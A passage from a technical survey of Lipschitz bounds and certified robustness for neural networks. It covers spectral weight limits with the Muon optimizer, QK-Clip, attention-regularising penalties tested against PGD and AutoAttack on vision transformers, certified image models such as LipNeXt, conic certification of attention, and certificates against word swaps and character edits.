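Newhouse and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW in about 1,600 training runs with small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 with small transformers on Shakespeare's text. Muon gave lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds. For AdamW, only the spectral hammer gave a competitive trade-off, but it doesn't guarantee a limit. In the CIFAR-10 runs with Muon, spectral normalization and the two caps gave a lower Lipschitz bound than ordinary weight decay and came within 1% of its accuracy.

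### From matrix norms to a whole-model bound

Newhouse and colleagues compute the root mean square (RMS) of the change to each token and measure the overall change by the largest of these values, which equals the max-token norm of the change divided by √d. Their calculation has two steps because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its input tokens.

The first step bounds the tokens' size at every layer. The embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input tokens, have an RMS of at most 1. If the tokens entering a block have an RMS of at most a, the output of attention is at most a/3 times the norms of the value and output matrices. Averaging the values can't enlarge them, and the factor 1/3 is part of the design. The output of a feed-forward layer is at most a/1.1289 times the norms of its two matrices. With N residual connections, the size bound after each block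 is

(1 − 1/N) · a + (1/N) · (bound on the block's output).

The second step bounds the sensitivity. If the network has Lipschitz bound L before a block and the block has bound B, the bound after the residual connection is

(1 − 1/N) · L + (1/N) · L · B.

For attention, B comes from a theorem about changes to the queries, keys and values. The output changes by at most max(1, |v| · max(|q|, |k|)) times the sum of those three changes, where |q|, |k| and |v| are the largest RMS values of any query, key and value. If all four attention matrices have norm σ, the queries, keys and values have an RMS of at most σa, and

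B = σ² · max(1, σ²a²).

For a feed-forward layer, B is the product of its two matrix norms. The paper also divides this product by 1.1289, mistakenly, because its rescaled GELU already has a maximum slope of 1. If the published bounds use the printed formula, they are slightly too small. Correcting the error multiplies a bound by at most about 4 over 12 feed-forward layers.

When every matrix norm is at most 1, the weighted residuals keep the Lipschitz bound at 1 at any depth. When the norms exceed 1, the bound on activation size can grow from layer to layer, and attention's Lipschitz constant grows with the square of that size bound.

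### Results on Shakespeare and internet text

On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer transformer that predicts one character at a time reached a validation loss of 1.29 with a Lipschitz bound below 2. A published baseline with six wider layers had a loss of 1.47 after two and a half times as many training steps. The comparison is biased towards the new model, because the baseline used AdamW and may not have been carefully tuned. The lowest loss in the experiments was 1.20, with a bound of about 6. To reach these losses, Newhouse and colleagues had to increase the learning rate for later layers by a factor of two per residual layer. They do not know why this was necessary.

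The larger test used a transformer with 145 million parameters and internet text. The baseline came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly:

| Model | Limit on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
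| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |

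The model that matched the baseline was trained on 2.8 billion tokens, four times as many as the baseline. The same architecture without weight limits diverged, so the limits replaced the stabilizing effect of normalization.

Most of the bound of 10 comes from the last step, where the model multiplies its output scores by 8. Spectral normalization let the matrix norms exceed their target by about 10%, which could account for the rest. With norms near 1, attention scores stay roughly between −1 and 1, a range too narrow for a head to put most of its weight on one token among many.

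LipsFormer was designed for images, and Newhouse and colleagues adapted it to text. They trained it with Muon for a fairer comparison, because it reached only 22.7% accuracy with AdamW. Its bound of 10¹³⁰ uses the Frobenius norm, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The calculation also sets n to 128, the head width, but in LipsFormer's theorem n is the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the published formula would give a bound about 10²² times higher over 12 attention layers, but the formula is loose, as the previous section showed. The accuracies are therefore a better basis for comparison than the exponents.

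### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

Suppose the model's top choice for the next token leads the runner-up by 10 in its output scores. There are about 50,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the Euclidean length of a change in the scores is about 224 times its RMS. The certified radius is then

10 / (√2 · 224 · L),

measured as the RMS of the change to each embedding. With L = 10, it is about 0.003, compared with a distance of about 1.4 between two unrelated embeddings of RMS 1. With L = 10²⁶⁴, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. Rounding in 64-bit arithmetic changes a number near 1 by about 10⁻¹⁶, so this certificate has no practical use.

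To see where the number comes from, suppose every matrix norm is exactly 16 and there are 24 residual connections, 12 around attention layers and 12 around feed-forward layers. The first step of the calculation then gives a maximum growth in token size of 4.5 times per attention layer and 10.4 times per feed-forward layer, or 47 times per pair. After 11 pairs, the bound on token size exceeds 10¹⁸.

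In the second step, each attention layer multiplies the Lipschitz bound by about 2,700a². This factor is 2,700 in the first layer, where a = 1, 6 million in the second, where a = 47, and about 10⁴⁰ in the twelfth. Multiplying all 24 factors gives about 10²⁷⁴. The reported bound is somewhat lower, presumably because some matrices had norms below 16.

The growth in the size bound contributes a factor of about 10²²¹ to this product, but the trained model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. Replacing a with 160 in every layer reduces the product to about 10¹⁰⁶. This is not a valid bound, because other inputs might produce larger activations. It is still enormous because the calculation assumes that every layer amplifies a change as much as it can and passes it on in the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

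Small activations are therefore evidence that the bound is loose, but they don't show that the model is robust. The function sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, yet its slope reaches 1,000. The baseline's large activations don't show that it is fragile either, since adding 148,480 to every output of a function does not change its Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues did not attack any of their transformers, so the true sensitivity of the 10²⁶⁴ model remains unknown.

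They suggest that a different architecture, or a measure other than a global Lipschitz bound, could avoid this growth with depth. They left existing, tighter methods of calculating bounds for future work.

### An attack test on simple image networks

Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on two fully connected networks with one hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619. Both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly.

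On 2,000 test images, the accuracy of the network with the smaller Lipschitz bound fell more slowly as the attacks grew stronger, and it took larger perturbations to fool it. The network gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images, but this probability also fell more slowly under attack.

The bounds look more useful after conversion to Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the network has 10 outputs, so the conversion multiplies the bounds by √(10/3072), giving 0.87 and 435. For a gap of 1 between the two highest class scores, the certified radii are 0.82 and 0.0016. The radii probably differ less in practice, because a less confident network tends to have smaller gaps.

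The networks differed in both optimizer and weight limit, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the bound. They also had no attention layers and reached only 45% accuracy on a ten-class task.

### Limiting attention scores in large models

The growth of attention scores during training is one source of instability, and developers of large language models usually deal with it directly. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), very large scores make attention too concentrated and cause spikes in the gradient.

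QK norm prevents this. If the normalized queries and keys have an RMS of 1 and the head width is 128, no score can exceed √128, or about 11.3, after the usual division by √128. Many implementations include a learned scale that can raise this limit.

Moonshot AI could not use QK norm in its trillion-parameter language model Kimi K2, because the model's memory-saving form of attention never constructs the full keys when generating text. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company also rejected soft-capping, which squashes large scores before softmax, because the dot products can still grow before the cap is applied.

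They instead introduced QK-Clip, which changes the weights. After each update, it checks the largest score S that each head produced on the current batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key matrices each by √(τ/S). For example, when τ = 100 and S = 400, it halves both matrices, which reduces that score to 100. Kimi K2's attention shares some key weights between heads, so QK-Clip does not change those weights and multiplies the matching query weights by τ/S.

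In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, attention scores under plain Muon quickly exceeded 1,000. Kimi K2 used QK-Clip with a threshold of 100 and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest scores stayed at the threshold for about the first 30% of training, then fell below it without further intervention. *Motif 3* also applies QK-Clip, every 10 steps, and raises the threshold from 100 to 200 for training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

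QK-Clip gives a weaker guarantee than a Lipschitz bound because it checks only the scores on training batches, and other inputs can produce larger ones. If no allowed tokens could produce a score above 100, Emadi's formula would limit a head's constant to 201‖V‖₂ in the max-token norm. QK-Clip would still leave the value matrices and feed-forward layers unrestricted.

High attention scores can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of up to about 4,800 in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and traces such scores to the biases on queries and keys. The scores hardly grew during further training, so clipping was unnecessary. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 4,800 and 4,799 give the same weights as 1 and 0.

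Training can still be unstable when attention scores are limited. In tests on small GPT-style models, *Musec* (2026) found that Muon with QK-Clip was more stable than plain Muon but still oscillated. At the highest learning rate, two of the three models with QK-Clip failed to converge, and the third finished with a much higher loss. A method that limits the spectrum of Muon's momentum remained stable at all the learning rates tested.

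### Weight limits at larger scales

Several methods from 2026 control the spectral norms of all hidden weight matrices in larger language models. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, hold each norm at a fixed value. Their optimizer removes the part of each update that would change the largest singular value, then rescales the matrix to correct the small remaining error. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) proposes a related method that avoids the rescaling by keeping updates orthogonal to the matrix's top singular vectors.

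Xie, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Their method reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps, compared with 12% fewer for Muon. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 56.4%, compared with 55.3% for Muon and 54.8% for AdamW. Each step took about 11% longer than with Muon. A simpler version that only rescales the matrices took 1% longer per step than Muon and scored 56.2%. Activations stayed at a steady size with their method, while some measures of activation size were about 100 times larger with AdamW.

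These results support weight limits as a way to train faster and more stably. They don't provide a Lipschitz bound, because the model keeps RMSNorm and QK norm, and the paper doesn't calculate a bound for the whole network.

RMSNorm can also undo much of what a weight limit does. An, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* that when they allowed larger weights, the learned scale γ in RMSNorm became smaller. In a 600-million-parameter model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed between 15.28 and 15.31 when they raised the spectral norm limit fivefold. Weight norms alone are therefore a poor measure of how sensitive such a model is.

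The weight limits mattered more when An and colleagues removed most of the RMSNorm layers from a 330-million-parameter model. At the highest learning rate, training diverged with plain Muon but remained stable with weight limits. The best loss was 2.739 with a spectral limit and 2.813 with plain Muon. This agrees with Newhouse and colleagues' finding that weight limits can partly replace normalization in stabilizing training, although An and colleagues kept QK norm and a few normalization steps without learned scales.

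Large models can have useful Lipschitz bounds. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained image classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and bounds low enough to certify robustness on ImageNet.

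## Attack tests and certified robustness in vision transformers

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from the other standard layers has one. This difference doesn't show that vision transformers are easier to fool than convolutional networks, because it disappears on images. Pixel values are bounded, so a vision transformer with GELU and a positive ε in LayerNorm has a finite Lipschitz constant over all possible images, as a convolutional network does.

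A finite Lipschitz constant gives little protection if it is large. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network, on one CIFAR-10 image. The top class scored 10.2 above the runner-up, but changing the image by about 0.07 in Euclidean distance erased that lead. Spread evenly over the image, this change is a third of a brightness step per pixel value. By the margin-to-radius formula, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 on the same image with a lead of only 0.34.

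Isolating the effect of attention requires training a transformer and a convolutional network on the same data with the same recipe, then attacking both in the same way. Otherwise, a difference in pretraining or data augmentation could explain the result. The attack tests by Yudin and colleagues compare vision transformers only with each other, so they can show whether reducing a transformer's sensitivity makes it more robust, but not whether a convolutional network would have been more robust still.

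### Two training penalties

*SpecFormer* adds a penalty on the weight matrices to the usual classification loss:

λ · Σ (‖W_Q‖₂² + ‖W_K‖₂² + ‖W_V‖₂²),

where W_V is the value weight matrix, written V in earlier sections, and the sum runs over all heads and layers. Power iteration estimates the spectral norms cheaply. The penalty reduced the largest singular values in every layer, compared with an ordinary vision transformer. Yudin and colleagues object that the Lipschitz bound behind the penalty is far above the true local constant, so it is unclear how much robustness a lower bound should bring.

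Their penalty, JaSMin, targets the attention weights instead. It uses their bound on the softmax Jacobian of a row, g₁ = p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the row's largest and second-largest weights. For each head, JaSMin takes either the logarithm of the largest g₁ in any row or the average of the logarithms over the rows. It sums these values over all heads and layers and multiplies the total by λ.

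This penalty rewards spread-out and concentrated rows alike. With 100 tokens, g₁ is 0.01 both for uniform weights and for a row with 0.99 on one token and the rest shared equally. A second version therefore penalizes the logarithm of g₁/g_k, where

g_k = p_k(1 − p_k + p_{k+1})

and p_k is the k-th largest weight. For k = 10, this ratio is 1 for the uniform row and 99 for the concentrated one, so the penalty favours rows that spread their attention over at least 10 tokens.

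Limiting the ratio also limits the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian. The k-th largest weight is at most 1/k, so g_k is too. If the ratio is at most γ, the norm is at most γ/k. With k = 10 and γ = 2, it is at most 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the worst case.

Both versions of JaSMin control only one factor in the bound for attention. Only ordinary weight decay limits the growth of the value matrices during training.

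### The CIFAR-100 test

Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used standard data augmentation but not adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

They then attacked the models in three ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, changing every pixel value by the full allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), run here for 4 steps, takes smaller steps and returns to the allowed range after each one. AutoAttack, run for 10 steps, combines several attacks and adjusts their settings automatically. A budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to two brightness steps.

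The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly:

| Model | No attack | FGSM, 2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.9 | 46.4 | 26.9 | 2.1 | 12.9 |
| SpecFormer, all three matrices, λ = 0.01 | 90.0 | 44.1 | 27.6 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| SpecFormer, values only, λ = 0.01 | 90.9 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| JaSMin, g₁, row average, λ = 0.01 | 89.0 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
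| JaSMin, g₁/g₁₀, row average, λ = 0.01 | 89.1 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 3.7 | 19.6 |
| JaSMin, g₁/g₁₀, worst row, λ = 0.001 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 15.4 |

JaSMin raised accuracy under the stronger PGD attack from 12.9% to as much as 19.6%. Under AutoAttack, every model's accuracy fell below 5%, and even the best model misclassified more than 95% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack.

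The PGD results greatly overstate the models' robustness. At a budget of 2/255, the unpenalized model kept 26.9% accuracy under PGD but only 2.1% under AutoAttack, so four steps of PGD failed on more than a quarter of the images that AutoAttack turned from right to wrong. The model that scored 19.6% under PGD at 4/255 has a true robust accuracy of at most 3.7% at that budget, because AutoAttack reduced it to 3.7% at 2/255 and any change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Its advantage over the unpenalized model under PGD may partly reflect how well a short attack works on each model.

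The newest version of the paper, which uses three random seeds, reports slightly smaller gains. Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, and under AutoAttack from 2.1% to 3.6%. Accuracy without an attack fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

A stronger penalty did not reliably help. With λ = 0.01 and k = 30, accuracy without an attack dropped to 86.5%, and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was only 14.4%. With k = 10 and λ = 0.1, the model classified images poorly even without an attack.

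On CIFAR-10, neither penalty was clearly better:

| Model | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.6 | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| SpecFormer, all three matrices, λ = 0.01 | 97.7 | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| JaSMin, g₁/g₁₀, worst row, λ = 0.001 | 98.2 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
| JaSMin, g₁, worst row, λ = 0.01 | 96.7 | 24.2 | 4.4 |

SpecFormer with the stronger penalty matched the last JaSMin model under both attacks and was a point more accurate without one.

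Yudin and colleagues also measured the model's local Lipschitz constant at every CIFAR-100 test image, leaving out the first layer, which turns patches into tokens. SpecFormer hardly changed the average constant. JaSMin reduced the constant considerably, but AutoAttack still fooled the network on nearly all the test images.

This is possible because a local constant at an image measures the network's sensitivity only to very small changes. Changing every one of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the image by 0.43 in Euclidean distance, and the network may be much more sensitive at points between the original and the changed image. The radius also depends on the gap between the top two scores, which a penalty can shrink.

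Adversarial training minimizes the highest loss that an attacker can find near each training image. The best such model cited by Brau and colleagues keeps 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but training it took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This robustness is not proven, since a stronger attack might still succeed. JaSMin adds little computation to training by comparison, but without tests on adversarially trained transformers, one can't tell whether the two methods would reinforce each other.

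### Why certified image models drop attention

An attack can only show that a model fails on particular images, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen distance.

The Lipschitz approach needs a bound close to the true constant. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a close one if every layer preserves distances, as orthogonal matrices do, because then no layer shrinks a change that the product counts as passed on in full. Attention does not preserve distances, and dividing its output by its bound would shrink most changes to a small fraction of their size.

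In LipShiFT, Menon and colleagues therefore replace attention with a shift, which moves some of each image patch's features to a neighbouring patch. The shift has no learned weights and is 1-Lipschitz. They build on ShiftViT, an earlier vision transformer that also replaces attention with shifts, and change its other parts to control the Lipschitz constant.

LipNeXt also mixes patches by shifting, and Hu and colleagues likewise dropped attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Each layer computes

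Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X holds the features at each image position and p is a learned position signal. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the features at one position. S moves a sixteenth of the features one step in each of four directions, wrapping around at the image edges. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. No step can increase the distance between two inputs.

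Unlike attention, S mixes the same neighbouring positions whatever the image contains, so a patch can influence a distant one only through many layers. Removing this mixing reduced LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the features instead of a quarter of them also reduced accuracy, to 79.0%.

### Why a shift and not a larger filter

Hu and colleagues state that, among filters that act on one feature at a time, the only ones that preserve distances are shifts, possibly combined with a change of sign. Their published proof has a gap, because it assumes that an inequality holds with equality, which is not always true. A simpler argument proves the result when the image is at least about twice as wide as the filter.

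A one-dimensional filter that preserves distances can have only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 to preserve length. To see why, suppose the filter has at least two nonzero entries, the first being a and the last b. A linear map that preserves distances also keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular. Two images that each have a single bright pixel, at different positions, are perpendicular, and the filter turns them into shifted copies of itself. If the pixels are placed so that the first nonzero entry of one copy falls on the last nonzero entry of the other, the copies overlap only there and their dot product is ab. Since ab is not zero, the outputs are not perpendicular, so the filter does not preserve distances. The same reasoning extends to two dimensions.

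The width condition is necessary because, on a three-pixel image that wraps around, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances but is not a shift. Ordinary images are wide enough to rule out such cases.

### Certified accuracy

A 1-Lipschitz network also needs large gaps between its class scores, or its certified radii will be tiny. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with a loss that requires a larger lead over the runner-up class. On ImageNet, they train for a radius 1.5 times the one they test.

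The table gives percentages of test images. Radii are Euclidean distances for pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Dataset and model size | Unaltered images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
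| CIFAR-100, 512 million, with generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The largest model for the full ImageNet dataset has 2 billion parameters. One version classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 41.2% at radius 36/255. Another version, trained for radius 1, classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about two thirds of a brightness step.

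These results can be compared roughly with the ViT-B attack tests. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.94/255 per value. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt is guaranteed to classify 22.2% of images correctly within that radius, while the best JaSMin model classified 4.2% correctly under AutoAttack with almost the same limit per value. LipNeXt is less accurate on unaltered images, at 57.4% compared with 89.0% for JaSMin, but part of that difference may come from ViT-B's pretraining on ImageNet.

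Larger models and more training data both improved certified accuracy. Without generated images, the previous best result on ImageNet at radius 36/255 was 37.6%, from BRONet, a convolutional network with 86 million parameters. Adding generated images raised BRONet's result to 40.7%, half a point below that of a LipNeXt model more than 20 times its size that did not use them. At radius 1, LipNeXt had a larger advantage, with 22.4% compared with 14.2% for an earlier convolutional network.

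In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The bounds must also hold despite numerical error. LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices with a truncated series, which leaves small errors, and restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. It also trains with low-precision numbers, so Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1% more than assumed, the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

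Errors in certification software can make its robustness guarantees false. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Power iteration can also lead to false guarantees. It approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and therefore overestimates the certified radius.

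In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues noted that no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. LipShiFT and LipNeXt don't fill this gap, because they obtain their bounds by removing the attention layer. Both still borrow other parts of the transformer's design, such as repeated blocks and position signals.

### Certifying a transformer by adding noise

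Randomized smoothing can certify a model without changing its layers. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

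This method also relies on a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed class probability gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, whatever the original model. Averaging over noise therefore gives even a classifier with dot-product attention a finite global bound, because the average can't change abruptly when the image changes by much less than the noise.

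The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which is slower and has to classify noisy images. Its probabilities can only be estimated by sampling, so a certificate has some chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%. LipNeXt needs one run to certify an image, but Hu and colleagues note that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands, so most tests of it use at most 1,000 images.

### Bounding attention around one input

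Another approach leaves attention unchanged and bounds its output for all inputs near a particular one. Shi and colleagues published such a verifier for transformers in 2020. These verifiers replace each nonlinear operation with simpler functions that bound it from above and below over the range its inputs can take. Combining these bounds through the network gives a bound on how far the output can move.

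CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each operation with linear functions. The resulting bound is valid but can be loose, because the operations cannot always reach their extremes together. Suppose a head has width 64, and its query and one key can each change by a vector of length at most 1. The dot product of these two changes, which is part of the change in the attention score, is at most 1. But any single coordinate of either vector could be as large as 1, so bounding the 64 coordinate products separately and adding the bounds gives 64.

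Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that any method that bounds operations one at a time with linear functions incurs this kind of loss, whichever functions it uses. Ataei also shows that if the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, one can compute the exact worst case efficiently. If the query also varies and the tokens lie in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. The difficulty comes from the product of query and key in the score, not from softmax. This product also makes the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention infinite.

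The conic method puts the unknown token changes, attention weights and their products into one matrix and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite. The true products always satisfy this condition, and standard solvers can handle it. The condition links the products, so they can't all take their extreme values independently. For softmax, the method represents the lower limit on each exponential exactly and uses a straight line as the upper limit.

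The line is accurate only over a short interval. If the logarithm of an attention weight can vary over a range of width w, the line exceeds the exponential by at most w²/8 times the largest possible weight. In GPT-2, moving every token by 0.1% of its length gave a median w of 0.24, for which the error is at most 0.7% of the largest possible weight. Moving the tokens by 1% gave a median w of 2.65, which raises this bound to 88%.

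Ataei tested the method on all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model with five short prompts. GPT-2 is a language model, but the method treats tokens as vectors and applies equally to image patches. Each test bounded one head's output in one direction while every token it read could move within a small ball. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the largest output found by search, as a percentage of the output's possible range of movement:

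| Allowed change, relative to token length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.2% | 18.6 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5% | 63.6 | 52.7 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 217 | 172 | 9.8 |

α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimizes its linear functions. Running it for up to 500 iterations barely improved the result, as the theory predicts. The conic bound was tighter for every head.

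The conic method was also much slower, taking a median of 22 seconds per bound, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN. At that speed, bounding all 144 heads for one position and one direction would take about 53 minutes. Each head in these tests processed only five tokens, whereas a head in ViT-L processes 196 patches from an image. Ataei proposed a simpler version whose size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

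The conic bound is much more specific than a global Lipschitz constant because it uses the input's actual tokens and attention weights. A global constant allows the same change around every input and in every direction, and if it is ten times too large, it remains so however small the perturbation is. The conic bound's error shrinks with the square of the radius, while the output's movement shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so halving a small radius roughly halves the relative error. However, the conic method requires solving a new problem for every input, whereas a known Lipschitz constant works for all of them.

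The conic method doesn't yet certify a whole transformer. Its tests start from tokens that LayerNorm has already processed, and they follow a change through only one head. Ataei also measured how loose bound propagation becomes across a full GPT-2 block, using the part of the output change that remains after subtracting the linear approximation. The theory predicted that bounding operations separately would overestimate this remainder by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were looser than predicted by a further factor of 1.26 to 2.34. Certifying a deep vision transformer this way would require a method that limits this looseness across many blocks, which Ataei leaves for future work.

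## Changed words and tokens in language models

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives two reasons why Lipschitz certificates for images don't carry over directly to text. First, an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only change a word by replacing it with another, which has a different embedding. The smallest possible change is therefore the distance to the nearest other embedding. Second, attackers can insert or delete text, which changes the number of tokens, so it is no longer possible to subtract the original input from the altered one.

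### From a Lipschitz bound to a guarantee for word swaps

If the attacker only replaces words, the length stays fixed and the margin formula applies to the embeddings. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has a Lipschitz bound of 2 in the Frobenius norm and, for one review, scores "positive" 2 points above "negative". The certified radius for that review is 2/(√2 · 2), or about 0.71.

Replacing "film" with "movie" moves one embedding by, say, 0.3, and replacing "good" with "great" moves another by 0.4. Together they move the input by √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, which is within the certified radius, so the answer can't change. A third swap of length 0.6 would bring the total to 0.78, which is outside the radius, so the guarantee would no longer apply. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the radius would be only 0.14. If no other word's embedding is within that distance of a word in the text, the certificate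 is valid but covers only the original text.

The guarantee depends only on the distance between embeddings, not on the words' meanings. If the embedding of "bad" were 0.5 from that of "good", the classifier would provably give the same answer for both.

Defences usually list the allowed swaps in advance. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) allows each word to be replaced by any of its 8 nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. So k swaps move the input by at most 0.5√k. If the top two scores differ by 2, certifying the prediction against any 10 allowed swaps requires a Lipschitz bound below 0.9.

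If the attacker may replace every word and the bound uses the max-token norm, any bound below 2.83 certifies all the swaps at once. For a 100-word review with nine options per word, one calculation would cover about 10⁹⁵ texts.

### Insertions and deletions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure changes to a text by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They use a related distance for the sequences of vectors that represent the characters inside the network. It aligns two sequences, then adds up the distances between matched vectors and the norms of unmatched ones.

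The LipsLev method covers convolutional classifiers that sum their features over all positions. It multiplies together bounds for the embeddings, each convolution and the final layer. The product, G, limits how much a single edit can change the gap between two class scores. The certified radius is the gap divided by G, rounded down, so a gap of 5 with G = 2 certifies two edits.

On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified 38.80% of texts against one character edit and 13.93% against two. Their method was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. Brau and colleagues describe it as a first step in bringing Lipschitz certificates to language. Attention is harder to certify this way because inserting a token reduces the attention weight on all the others and changes the positions of those after it.

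Randomized smoothing also works for text. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies robustness to a number of changed words. *AdaptDel* (2025) covers insertions, deletions and replacements by classifying copies of the text with random parts deleted.

### How much one token can matter

In a long text, a single token may have little influence on a transformer's output. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one of n tokens, other than the last, moves the output at the last position by at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the model's weights. The proof requires every component to be Lipschitz on the inputs it receives.

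The reason is that no token can hold much attention when n is large. As an earlier section showed, if all scores lie between −c and c, no attention weight exceeds e^(2c)/n. Consider the output at some other position, and let o be the average it would give without the changed token. Before the change, the output differs from o by at most the token's weight times the distance between its value and o. The same holds after the change. If tokens have length at most 1 and ‖V‖₂ = 1, the output therefore moves by at most

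4e^(2c)/n.

For c = 1 and 1,000 tokens, this is 0.03.

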